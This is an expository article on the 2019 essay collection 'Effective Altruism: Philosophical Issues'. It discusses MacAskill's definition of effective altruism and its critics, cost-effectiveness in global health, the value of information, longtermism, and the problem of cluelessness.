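# Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues (2019), edited by Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer

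## The book and its definition of effective altruism

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to work out which uses of their time and money do the most good, and then act on the answer. On 19 September 2019 Oxford University Press published *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*, fifteen essays by philosophers, economists and political theorists on the thinking behind the movement. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" inspired much of the movement, wrote the foreword. The editors were Hilary Greaves, then professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of its Global Priorities Institute, and Theron Pummer, then senior lecturer in philosophy at St Andrews.

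The movement was still young. Its name goes back to December 2011, when seventeen people who needed a title for a new umbrella charity settled by vote on the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two books for general readers followed in 2015, Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the seventeen. In 2017 the journal *Essays in Philosophy* gave a whole issue to the subject, which MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, his introduction to the issue, called the first academic volume on the idea. So the Oxford collection was the first multi-author academic book on effective altruism, though not the first academic volume of any kind. By subject rather than in running order, its chapters are:

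- **What effective altruism is:** William MacAskill, "The Definition of Effective Altruism".
- **Comparing ways of doing good:** Toby Ord, "The Moral Imperative Toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health"; Amanda Askell, "Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information"; Jeff Sebo and Laurie Paul, "Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience"; James Snowden, "Should We Give to More Than One Charity?"; Nick Beckstead, "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future".
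- **What givers owe:** Ben Sachs, "Demanding the Demanding"; Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith, "On Satisfying Duties to Assist"; Travis Timmerman, "Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem"; Richard Yetter Chappell, "Overriding Virtue"; Andreas Mogensen, "The Callousness Objection".
- **Politics, power and individual influence:** Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee, "Effective Altruism, Global Poverty, and Systemic Change"; Emma Saunders-Hastings, "Benevolent Giving and the Problem of Paternalism"; Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, "The Hidden Zero Problem"; Stephanie Collins, "Beyond Individualism".

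Greaves's paper "Cluelessness", which readers often associate with this collection, appeared in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* in 2016 and is not in the book.

Balfour (2021), in *Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer (eds.), Effective Altruism*, called the collection "a valuable contribution to the growing literature on effective altruism". Berg (2020), in *Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer, Effective Altruism*, found it highly worth reading, though she had expected a chapter on animals and noticed that a few of the later essays scarcely mention effective altruism. Whether an essay on the duty to help strangers belongs in the book depends on what effective altruism is, and the opening chapter's account of it includes no such duty.

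Readers need three terms to follow that chapter. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more wellbeing. Impartial welfarism is the narrower thesis that doing good means promoting wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. It is a thesis about what is good, not about which acts are right or wrong. Because nobody knows in advance what a donation will achieve, effective altruists commonly compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme certain to save ten lives has an expected value of ten lives. One with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 2,000 lives has an expected value of twenty, so it ranks higher even though it will most likely save nobody.

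### Defining as engineering

MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, treats defining the term as something like engineering, which means making new moral concepts whose wide use would improve the world. He thinks there is room for this alongside the usual work of moral philosophers, which is more like science because they look for general truths about right and wrong. He does not claim that his definition describes anything fundamental about morality. He wants it to match what people in the movement do and what its leaders understand by the term. He also wants it to have as much public value as possible, so people of many moral views should be able to use it, and it should still be definite enough to change what they do. Balfour doubts that one definition can meet both aims, since one that covers everything effective altruists believe may be too vague to be useful, while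 one built for use may fail to capture what the term means.

Earlier definitions all involved doing as much good as possible, but they differed on whether to mention evidence, and only Singer's said that we *should* do the most good we can. In MacAskill's definition, effective altruism has two parts. The first is the intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to discover "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources", with an impartial welfarist reading of "the good" as a working assumption. The second is the practical project of using those findings to try to improve the world.

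He lists four features of this definition and regards two as uncontroversial, namely that it is maximizing and that it is science-aligned. It is maximizing only about how far a person's gift goes, not how much she gives. "Science" is meant broadly and includes theoretical models and rigorous argument. He agrees that it would be naive to trust only randomized controlled trials, as critics sometimes suppose effective altruists do, because no trial can measure the chance of human extinction over the next two centuries or settle a question in ethics.

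### No duty in the definition

The third feature is that the definition is non-normative, meaning that it makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. It does not, for example, require everyone to give a tenth of their income. MacAskill argues against including a required level of sacrifice partly by citing surveys. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including such a requirement in the definition and 12.5 per cent wanted one. (He does not give the number of leaders, but all his figures from this survey fit a group of forty.) Ordinary members were more divided. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent saw effective altruism more as a duty or obligation, and 37.7 per cent saw it more as an opportunity. The sample was not random, since anyone in the community could answer, and he treats the result as only suggestive. The choice of answers also mattered.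 When the 2015 members' survey offered "both" as an option, 42 per cent chose it, 34 per cent chose opportunity alone and 21 per cent chose obligation alone.

The members' figures establish disagreement, which is all he needs from them. But his first aim refers to the leaders' understanding of the term, so the majority of members who thought first of duty had no direct influence on the definition.

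MacAskill's remaining reasons concern usefulness. On most plausible moral views, there is some reason to do good and wellbeing has some value, so people who hold these views can use an answer to how a given sum can do the most good. They would immediately disagree over a claim about how much everyone owes, whatever their income and circumstances. Giving What We Can, an organization whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most cost-effective, tried recruiting people by describing giving as an obligation and as an opportunity. Describing it as an opportunity worked much better, though MacAskill admits that this evidence is anecdotal. He adds that how to do the most good has had much less attention than how much good one must do.

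The definition could have included a milder normative claim: if you are going to use resources to do good, you ought to do the most good you can with them, within moral limits. MacAskill concedes that his case for excluding this claim is weaker, though 70 per cent of the leaders he surveyed still preferred a wholly non-normative definition, with 20 per cent against. He objects that the claim would cover someone who has already given away most of what she has and now wants to give a little to a less effective charity that is dear to her. Whether she does wrong is highly controversial, and a definition that took a side would lose supporters. Saying only that there is some reason to do as much good as possible would avoid the dispute, but that claim is too weak to be interesting.

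### Whose good, and which goods

The fourth feature, tentative impartial welfarism, had the least support. Of the leaders, 52.5 per cent favoured including welfarism and impartiality and 25 per cent did not. MacAskill arrives at it largely by elimination. If effective altruism meant doing the most good according to any view of the good, a white supremacist who carefully maximized his own idea of the good would count as an effective altruist. If it meant doing the most good according to one exact theory, it would misdescribe a community that argues vigorously about such theories. Admitting only "reasonable" views would require an account of which views are reasonable.

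So he states the condition that two worlds, A and B, are equally good if they contain exactly the same finite set of individuals and everyone in A can be paired one-to-one with someone in B who has the same level of wellbeing. MacAskill and Pummer (2020) give an example in *Effective Altruism*, their entry for the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*. In one outcome Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100; in the other Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100. We can tell that the two outcomes are equally good without knowing anything more about the three people.

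The white supremacist fails this condition, because on his view it matters which person has the 100 units. So does a nationalist who counts foreigners for less. The condition also excludes art and biodiversity as goods in themselves, since two worlds alike in wellbeing are equally good even if one has more paintings or more species. It leaves open whether a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, and it leaves open the value of creating new people, since both worlds have the same population. It does not imply that more wellbeing is better than less, because a theory that ranked more miserable worlds higher would satisfy it. The informal statement that doing good means *promoting* wellbeing is needed to rule that theory out.

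MacAskill's chapter can look inconsistent about a donor who values rainforests for their own sake, because he says both that the definition excludes such views and that effective altruism is compatible with them. MacAskill and Pummer resolve this in their encyclopedia entry by pointing out that a person can take up a project aimed at wellbeing while believing that other things are good too, and can pursue those in a second project. The donor may therefore be an effective altruist, but her gift to the rainforest for its own sake is not an act of effective altruism. This verdict is provisional, because in the chapter MacAskill justifies the focus on wellbeing by his belief that, as the world is now, the best ways of promoting wellbeing are broadly the best ways of promoting the good as a whole. He would revise the definition if the community came to think otherwise. He does not say how the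 revised definition would exclude the white supremacist, though presumably it would still have to require impartiality after dropping the restriction to wellbeing.

MacAskill derives cause-neutrality from maximization and impartial welfarism together. To be cause-neutral is to be open in principle to working on any problem, and to choose only by where one can do the most good. A donor whose mother died of cancer therefore has no reason, on that account, to prefer cancer research. If she is an oncologist, her training may give her a reason, because MacAskill and Pummer allow that people with different skills can do more good on different problems. The same openness extends to means, including political ones, and MacAskill uses this to answer the complaint that the movement ignores systemic change.

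### The difference from utilitarianism

Journalists and academics have often, and understandably, taken effective altruism for utilitarianism under a new name. *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a review essay on the 2015 books by Singer and MacAskill, traces the movement's ancestry to Bentham and Mill. MacAskill reports that in the 2017 members' survey, 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6 per cent towards other forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Only 3.9 per cent chose deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. He warns that the labels may have confused people, since one respondent turned out to think that "utilitarianism" covers any theory that a utility function can represent.

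Effective altruism still differs from utilitarianism on MacAskill's definition. Utilitarianism requires people to give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, but effective altruism makes no claim about whether they must. MacAskill also has effective altruists work within side-constraints, moral limits such as the ban on violating people's rights, whereas utilitarianism forbids no means in itself. And utilitarians identify the good with the sum of wellbeing, while effective altruists may care about equality too. MacAskill and Pummer call it a category mistake to confuse the two, because utilitarianism is a theory of which acts are right and effective altruism is something people do.

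Lichtenberg (2020), however, argues that most understandings of effective altruism imply some version of consequentialism. In her view, consequentialism need not include an obligation to maximize the good, only the view that producing more good is always morally better than producing less. If she is right about this, the absence of duties does not by itself make effective altruism non-consequentialist. MacAskill's definition technically avoids this objection, because a project is not a claim about what is morally better. But anyone who recommends the project needs some claim about value to support the recommendation, and Lichtenberg's point applies to that claim.

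In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Alice Crary criticizes the consequentialist outlook that has shaped the movement's writings and institutions, setting aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist. No definition of effective altruism can answer a criticism of the movement's actual outlook. But the criticism has some bearing on MacAskill's definition, since one of his two aims in defining effective altruism was to match the movement's practice.

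### Can a project do without obligations?

The reviewers' main objection is that the definition includes no duty to do good. Singer argued in 1972, from the case of a child drowning in a pond, that people who can prevent great harm with little sacrifice ought to do so. The book's second chapter, by Ord, presents cost-effectiveness in global health as a moral imperative. Balfour finds the non-normative definition out of keeping with both. Berg argues that if effective altruism is merely a project that some people adopt, the limits of duty have no bearing on it, and much of the book's second half does not seem to apply to it. For example, Barry and Lawford-Smith ask what it takes to satisfy a duty to assist, and Mogensen asks whether it can be callous to pass by a child nearby in order to do more good elsewhere. Berg suggests that the movement may yet stop presenting itself as non-normative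 if Sachs is right that it avoids talk of obligation for fear of putting people off, and that the psychological evidence, which he accepts is far from settled, does not show that large demands would backfire. She also contrasts the leaders' views with the members', but gives the share of leaders who wanted a non-normative definition as 80 per cent. The correct figure is 70 per cent, and 80 per cent is the share who opposed a sacrifice requirement.

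Some chapters' arguments hold under either definition. In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman separates the claim that one should do the most good from the commitment to doing it. Berg reports that Timmerman thinks his puzzle arises for both, because a person committed to a goal ought to take the most effective means to it, even if this "ought" need not be moral.

One reply to the objection as a whole is that people may have a duty to practise effective altruism even if its definition includes no duty. In 2017 MacAskill compared effective altruism with science, which is also a project rather than a body of claims. Whether governments ought to fund science is a reasonable question, but the answer is not part of the definition of science. MacAskill and Pummer likewise say that normative claims can support or oppose effective altruism, as they can any other activity.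 On this reading, the chapters on duty ask why, and how far, people should take up the project. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but not Berg's further remark that a movement has to stand for something.

Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* bases a rival account on something close to that remark. Berkey drafted the paper before MacAskill's chapter appeared and says in a note that the two views are incompatible. His evidence is what effective altruists praise and blame. They criticize spending on luxuries, gifts to the local opera house and giving that follows personal attachment. He infers that they believe that people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act, that everyone's needs matter equally wherever they live (he calls this Cosmopolitan Impartiality), and that we should decide how to help using the best evidence we can reasonably get. He adds a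 fourth commitment, that well-off people have at least some unconditional obligation to help.

Berkey defends the fourth by pointing out that effective altruists criticize the rich man who spends everything on himself. They have no ground for doing so *as effective altruists* unless their view includes an unconditional obligation. A conditional obligation to give well if one gives at all is not enough. If someone may keep his money to improve his golf, he may equally give it to a pet cause, since giving up either would be a sacrifice. Berkey also argues that people who sincerely hold that everyone's needs matter equally must let that belief govern some of their conduct. He finds it hard to see how a movement, as opposed to a club, could regard its own values as optional, and he doubts that anyone committed to the civil rights movement saw its values that way.

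MacAskill's and Berkey's accounts disagree about a multi-millionaire who gives 0.1 per cent of her income to excellent charities. If she earns $5 million, she gives $5,000 a year. MacAskill and Pummer cite a figure of about $3,500 per malaria death prevented, so her gift can be expected to save a life each year. On MacAskill's definition she is engaged in effective altruism, which concerns how well she uses what she sets aside. Berkey thinks she cannot plausibly claim to be, because she has sacrificed next to nothing, though he does not say how much would be enough. MacAskill and Pummer's encyclopedia entry suggests a middle position, that the millionaire does effective altruism but very little of it, because it compares being an effective altruist to being a fast runner, which is a matter of doing it enough or simply of degree.

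Berkey's account fits the movement's moral tone better than MacAskill's does. However, some of the 37.7 per cent who answered "opportunity" in 2017 presumably deny that they have any obligation to give, and by his test they are not effective altruists, no matter how much they give. It is also unclear that the criticisms he lists need to be grounded in the definition. A member who condemns the rich man's spending can appeal to her own moral views, as a chemist can when condemning the misuse of chemistry.

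### The definition after 2019

The most substantial change to the definition came in MacAskill and Pummer's encyclopedia entry. The 2019 chapter discusses side-constraints but does not include them in the two clauses of its definition. MacAskill and Pummer add them in response to the objection that always trying to do the most good may involve stealing, lying or neglecting one's family. They first reply that this is no objection to trying *some* of the time, but they acknowledge that the reply is not wholly satisfactory, since a perfect effective altruist, who always tried to do the most good, might still have to do wrong. So they define effective altruism as a search for whatever does the most good, together with an attempt to act on the results "without violating constraints". Clark and Pummer use the same qualified form in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*. A utilitarian can accept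 it too, because if there are no such constraints, the qualification rules nothing out. Theft for the sake of giving now falls outside effective altruism by definition, but the definition does not address whether the movement's ideas might tempt people to it.

That question became public after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Partly in response, Pummer edited a special issue of the journal *Public Affairs Quarterly* (volume 38, issue 1). In an interview with the journal's publisher, the University of Illinois Press, he complained that people were "cheering or booing rather than listening to each other". He still treats effective altruism as a project, that of doing as much for other people as one's money, time and other resources allow. But he also argues, without relying on consequentialism,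 that morality often requires us to direct our help where it does more good. His position is perhaps the best evidence that the project view is compatible with a belief in duty.

In the same issue, Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) keeps the project but adds a value claim, that taking part is good and morally better than not taking part. He does not say that it is obligatory. He calls the underlying philosophy beneficentrism, the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among one's central projects in life. This view can guide a choice between two generous acts without justifying blame for the person who picks the lesser. It falls between MacAskill's position and Berkey's, and it meets Berg's demand that the movement stand for something with a weaker claim than Berkey's. Others define effective altruism by a claim. Weltman, reviewing *The Good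 It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of critical essays, describes a movement according to which we have reason to prefer more effective altruism to less. That is close to the thin claim MacAskill had thought not very interesting.

Two later criticisms concern the engineering itself. Sebo (2024), a contributor to the 2019 volume, observes that being a practical project protects effective altruism from the complaint that it demands too much, but may expose it to the complaint that it is "esoteric". Critics use this word of utilitarianism when it implies that nobody should accept it in practice. Such a theory might still be true, but it is much less clear that a project with this feature could be the right one to pursue. The other criticism is about candour. MacAskill had written that insiders understand effective altruism quite differently from the general public, and he meant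 to correct the public's understanding. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023) quotes the same remark to support a more suspicious reading, that the vagueness of the public message serves a purpose.

Both ways of speaking are still in use. In 2026 *What is Effective Altruism?*, the website of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, introduced the subject as the question of how we can do the most good, which is almost exactly how MacAskill words the project. It also listed a talk called "Our Great Privileges Confer Great Responsibility".

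## Comparing ways of doing good: cost, evidence and the far future

Ord (2019), in *The moral imperative toward cost-effectiveness in global health*, argues that people who spend health budgets without regard to cost-effectiveness let many die whom the same money could have saved. He first made the argument in a 2013 essay of the same title for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and the figures here come from that essay. His opening example is a $40,000 budget for fighting blindness. It would pay either for one guide dog in the United States, including training for the dog and its owner, or for operations in Africa that reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, at less than $20 per patient cured. If people matter equally, the operations do more than 2,000 times as much good.

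Most budgets involve less obvious comparisons. To compare different kinds of benefit, Ord uses the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. A condition's DALYs are the years of life lost to it plus the years lived with it, with the second figure weighted by severity. Deafness has a weight of about a third, so a condition that makes someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early accounts for 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. Reasonable people choose different weights, which can change a result by up to a factor of two. Ord thinks this matters little when the options differ by a factor of a hundred.

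Ord takes his estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 survey of 108 interventions. They range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5, so the best intervention does about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst and 60 times as much as the median. Within HIV and AIDS alone, educating high-risk groups does 1,400 times as much as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS. Ord allows that the true spread may be smaller, but even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, the best would still do 150 times as much good as the worst. He adds that no serious moral consideration counts against favoring the most cost-effective interventions. This is less obvious for patients whose illness happens to be expensive to treat, since a policy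 of always buying the cheapest DALYs gives them no chance of treatment.

Some of the estimates were badly wrong. The charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure for treating intestinal worms, which the survey ranked second of all its interventions. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) reports that GiveWell found five errors, and that correcting them raised the cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY. The correction reduces the benefit from about 293 DALYs per $1,000 to about 3, which is below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected calculation was too harsh, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY. Ord's essay came out two years later and still relies on the published survey. One bad entry does not remove the whole spread in cost-effectiveness, but an error in an intervention's favour would tend to move it towards the top of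 the ranking.

80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) tests Ord's pattern on later data. (80,000 Hours is a careers advice charity that Ord advises.) In the survey's third edition, the top 2.5 per cent of interventions average 170 DALYs per $1,000, against a median of 4 and a mean of 17, so the spread is still wide. But a donor choosing today cannot expect to gain that much. The best measured results are usually partly luck, and large funders have already paid for many of the best interventions, such as childhood vaccination. Bednets against malaria scored 90 DALYs per $1,000 in the 2006 survey and about 6 on GiveWell's 2022 figures. Choosing well also gains less over a random pick than the median suggests, because a random pick can be expected to achieve the mean, which is several times higher. 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable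 interventions in a field are actually 3 to 10 times better than its mean. Ord's moral argument can hold with ratios far below 15,000. If one programme saves three times as many people as another, an official who picks the worse one for no good reason leaves two people to die for every one saved.

### The value of finding out

Askell (2019) argues in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* that when a well-tested programme and a barely tested one have the same expected value, donors should prefer the barely tested one, because trying it produces evidence that can improve later decisions. Many donors instead prefer the well-tested programme.

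In *The Moral Value of Information*, a talk on the same theme, Askell (2017) explains the idea with two coins. One has been tossed a million times and came up heads about half the time, and the other has never been tossed. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. A run of five heads would hardly change that estimate for the tested coin, but it could change it a good deal for the untested one. Askell calls an estimate resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it much. Information tends to be worth more where estimates are not resilient, because it is more likely to change what someone does.

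Her main example is a new drug, at $100 a patient, that will turn out to add either two years of life or ten, with equal probability. Established drugs at the same price add five years on average. Doctors who prescribe the new drug on its expected value gain six years per patient. A $5,000 trial that settled the question would raise the average to 7.5 years, because doctors would return to the old drugs if the new one added only two years. The same $5,000 spent on treatment would give fifty patients six years each, or 300 years in total, so the trial makes up for those years after 200 further patients. In her talk, Askell puts the threshold at 2,000, which is more cautious than her figures require.

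An option that is worse by itself can still be worth choosing for the information it provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that option A saves 10 lives a round for certain, while option B saves either 0 or 18 a round with equal chance, and one round of B reveals which. B saves 9 lives a round in expectation, so A is better if there is only one round. Over two rounds, choosing A twice saves 20 lives. Trying B first saves 9 in expectation in the first round. The donor then keeps B if it saved 18 and switches to A if it saved nobody, which saves 14 on average in the second round, for an expected total of 23.

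The calculation works only if the donor sees the result and can act on it. Askell also accepts that ties may be rare, because someone who starts out sceptical will expect little from any programme that lacks good evidence. Some work also gives almost no feedback. For example, a donor who pays for a year of research into preventing human extinction will probably never learn whether it helped.

Askell suggests that large donors may need to spread their money more widely in order to learn. In *Should We Give to More Than One Charity?*, Snowden considers the more common habit of splitting donations. A donor with $1,000 who wants to do the most expected good has reason not to split it, because her gift is too small to use up the best charity's opportunities, and every dollar she moves to the second-best does less good. Spreading risk is also harder to justify with donations than with one's own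 savings, because the people in need depend on the combined giving of all donors, which one person's split hardly changes. A foundation, by contrast, can give a charity so much that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

People also give their working lives, and Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, discuss choices that change the person who makes them. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some change what they care about. A student who plans to work in finance and give away most of her salary cannot fully know what that life is like, and after ten years of it she may care less about strangers. She has to decide whether to choose by the values she has now or by those she expects to have. This problem is perhaps milder for an effective altruist than for someone choosing a career for her own happiness,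 because the effective altruist is mostly concerned with the good of other people. A change in her values then matters mainly because it affects how much she will give, which she still has to predict without fully knowing what she will be like.

### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead's chapter, *A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, returns to the thesis of his doctorate. The steps below come from the dissertation and not from the chapter. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, reasons as follows:

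1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do now would be expected to change the course of our descendants' development by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future has such value and we can change its course to that extent, then what matters most in expectation, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for that course.
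5. Therefore that is what matters most.

Beckstead uses "matters" to refer to good and bad consequences for the world, leaving other moral considerations aside, and "humanity" to include any valuable successors of our species. The dissertation supports the argument with four assumptions: that each period of history adds its value to the whole independently of the others, that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, that a period's value doesn't depend on when it occurs, and that the value of a gamble is its expected value.

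Later longtermists quantified the argument. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what we do now, or the most important. If humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, with ten billion people in each century, that future contains 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁷ people. A 0.1 per cent chance of that future gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, expected future people. Greaves and MacAskill use this figure as the lowest of three estimates in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They suppose that $1 billion spent on making AI safe would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, $100 lowers the chance by one in a trillion, which is worth 100 expected lives. MacAskill and Pummer cite a cost of $3,500 per malaria death prevented, at which $100 saves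 about 0.03 of a life.

The 0.1 per cent needs defending. If the risk of extinction were the same in every century, it would have to be about one in 1.4 million for humanity to have a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting ten million centuries. Yet in *The Precipice* (2020) Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. So longtermists who accept both figures must give some credence to a future in which the danger falls almost to nothing. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) examines the case in which the risk stays constant. If the risk in every century is *r* and each century that humanity survives has value *v*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *fv*, whatever *r* is. On these assumptions, abolishing all the risk in this century would be worth one more century of human life, which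 is a great deal but not astronomical.

A longtermist can answer that even a small credence in a very safe future makes the expected value enormous. The case then depends on small probabilities of vast outcomes. Beckstead admits in his dissertation that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finitely good one.

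That conclusion is harder to avoid than it looks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She may swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years with 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each swap seems wise, but after 50,000 of them her chance of any further life is less than one in 10²¹. To avoid this outcome, she must at some point refuse a life ten times as long because its probability is a tenth of a per cent lower. In his dissertation, Beckstead offers no solution and recommends that we go on using our inconsistent principles "tastefully", which is candid but gives a grantmaker little guidance. Some longtermists reply that the risk of extinction is not tiny. That is true of the total risk, but on Greaves and MacAskill's figures $100 changes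 it by only one in a trillion.

Other critics reject the assumption that adding good lives makes the world better. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for people who exist or will exist anyway, so people who never come to exist lose nothing if we go extinct. Beckstead argues that such views face extreme difficulties. For instance, someone who gives no weight to extra lives can see nothing bad in creating a child who would only suffer. If she counts the miserable lives but not the happy ones, she may have to welcome extinction. Longtermists can also point to work that would improve future lives without adding to their number, but this reply has limited force. A policy with large effects also changes which people come to exist, so on a strict person-affecting view it is hard to say that the policy makes anyone better off.

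### Cluelessness

Even if the far future counts as much as Beckstead thinks, donors still have to predict how their gifts will affect it. In a separate 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks whether they can. Her question bears on every comparison in the book, including Ord's, because bednets have distant effects too.

She starts with someone helping an old lady across the road, a trivial act that delays some other people by a few seconds. That evening a couple among them conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of the help. These effects almost certainly matter more than the help itself, and we cannot expect them to cancel out, because the size of a sum of *n* independent random effects tends to grow with the square root of *n*. So nobody can know which act will turn out better.

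Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should consider the two equally probable, so they cancel out in the expected values, leaving only the effects we can foresee. James Lenman objected in 2000 that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, by which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. If we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower if we divide them into red, blue, green and so on. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since medical statisticians rely on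 one.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it highly for the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population, because they may have children of their own and because parents may have fewer babies when fewer die. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the children saved. The principle of indifference does not help, because the arguments that the world has too many people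 are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that clinics funded from abroad weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care.

One response is to settle on a best guess about the probabilities and maximize expected value. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she also explores the view that when the evidence does not favour one set of probabilities, we should consider all the reasonable ones. The bednets have the higher expected value on some of these sets but not on others. A permissive rule then allows any act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every set. Greaves thinks this makes the donor's choice too much like one between two equally good options, and nobody is troubled by a choice of that kind. She tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. She is also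 unsure how much the problem matters, since choosing a job or deciding whether to have children meets the same three conditions, and most people do both without paralysis.

Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) draws a stronger conclusion from the permissive rule, which he calls the maximality rule. Given how little we know about indirect effects, the rule would allow a donor to choose the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, over the Against Malaria Foundation. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that gives proper weight to the long run and to our uncertainty, and still supports the rankings that effective altruists usually give. He does not claim that the two charities do equal good, but if he is right, Ord's figures do not show that a donor who picks the less cost-effective charity makes a mistake. A donor can avoid this conclusion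 by rejecting the maximality rule, or by claiming to know the probabilities more exactly than Mogensen thinks anyone can.

### Aiming at the far future

Longtermists often answer that cluelessness is a reason to aim at the far future directly. A donor who buys bednets chooses them for their effects over the next few years, and their long-run effects are a by-product that may be good or bad. If she pays instead to reduce the risk of extinction, her reasons concern the largest effects. Extinction is also permanent, so preventing it makes a lasting difference. Greaves expressed sympathy for this answer in a 2020 talk, *Evidence, Cluelessness and the Long Term*.

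Critics reply that Greaves's three conditions also apply here. A longer future is good only if the lives in it are good on balance, and it might contain tyranny or factory farming on a vast scale. Attempts to secure that future can also backfire. For example, research meant to make AI safer may help companies build powerful systems sooner. So aiming at the far future helps most if one is already fairly confident that survival is good and that the chosen work makes it more likely. There may also be consequences that nobody has thought of, and so nobody has assigned them probabilities. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) lists "Cluelessness, Unawareness, and Deep Uncertainty" among its research topics.

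In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney treats the predictability of our effects on the future as a matter of degree. In his models, later events may at any time wipe out the difference we make today, so our influence is less likely to last the further ahead we look. He finds that longtermism still does well if we simply maximize expected value. On some views of the world, however, most of that value comes from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, such as a civilization spreading through space. People who think it fanatical to act on such probabilities may then have no reason to put the far future first.

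In 2025 Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. In one chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney observe that the standard arguments for longtermism concern a few risks and a small set of decisions, such as how to spend the next philanthropic dollar. It would take much more to show that the far future determines the value of our options in nearly every choice, now and in the coming decades. They reach no firm conclusion on whether it does. Their position is more modest than the one many critics of longtermism attack.

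In the same year MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* argued that longtermists have paid too much attention to survival and too little to how good the future will be if we survive. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 per cent of the value it could, so that the expected result is 8 per cent of what is possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, whereas making any surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill takes seriously the worry that mere survival may not be worth much. But it is presumably harder to know which institutions or values will serve people well in a million years than to know that extinction would leave no people at all, so cluelessness is a bigger problem for his proposal than for preventing extinction.

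### How funders divide the money

Donors have had to choose between causes while philosophers still disagree. MacAskill reports that in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advised the foundation Good Ventures, spent 42 per cent of its money on global health and development and 15 per cent on potential risks from advanced AI. In 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and it directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

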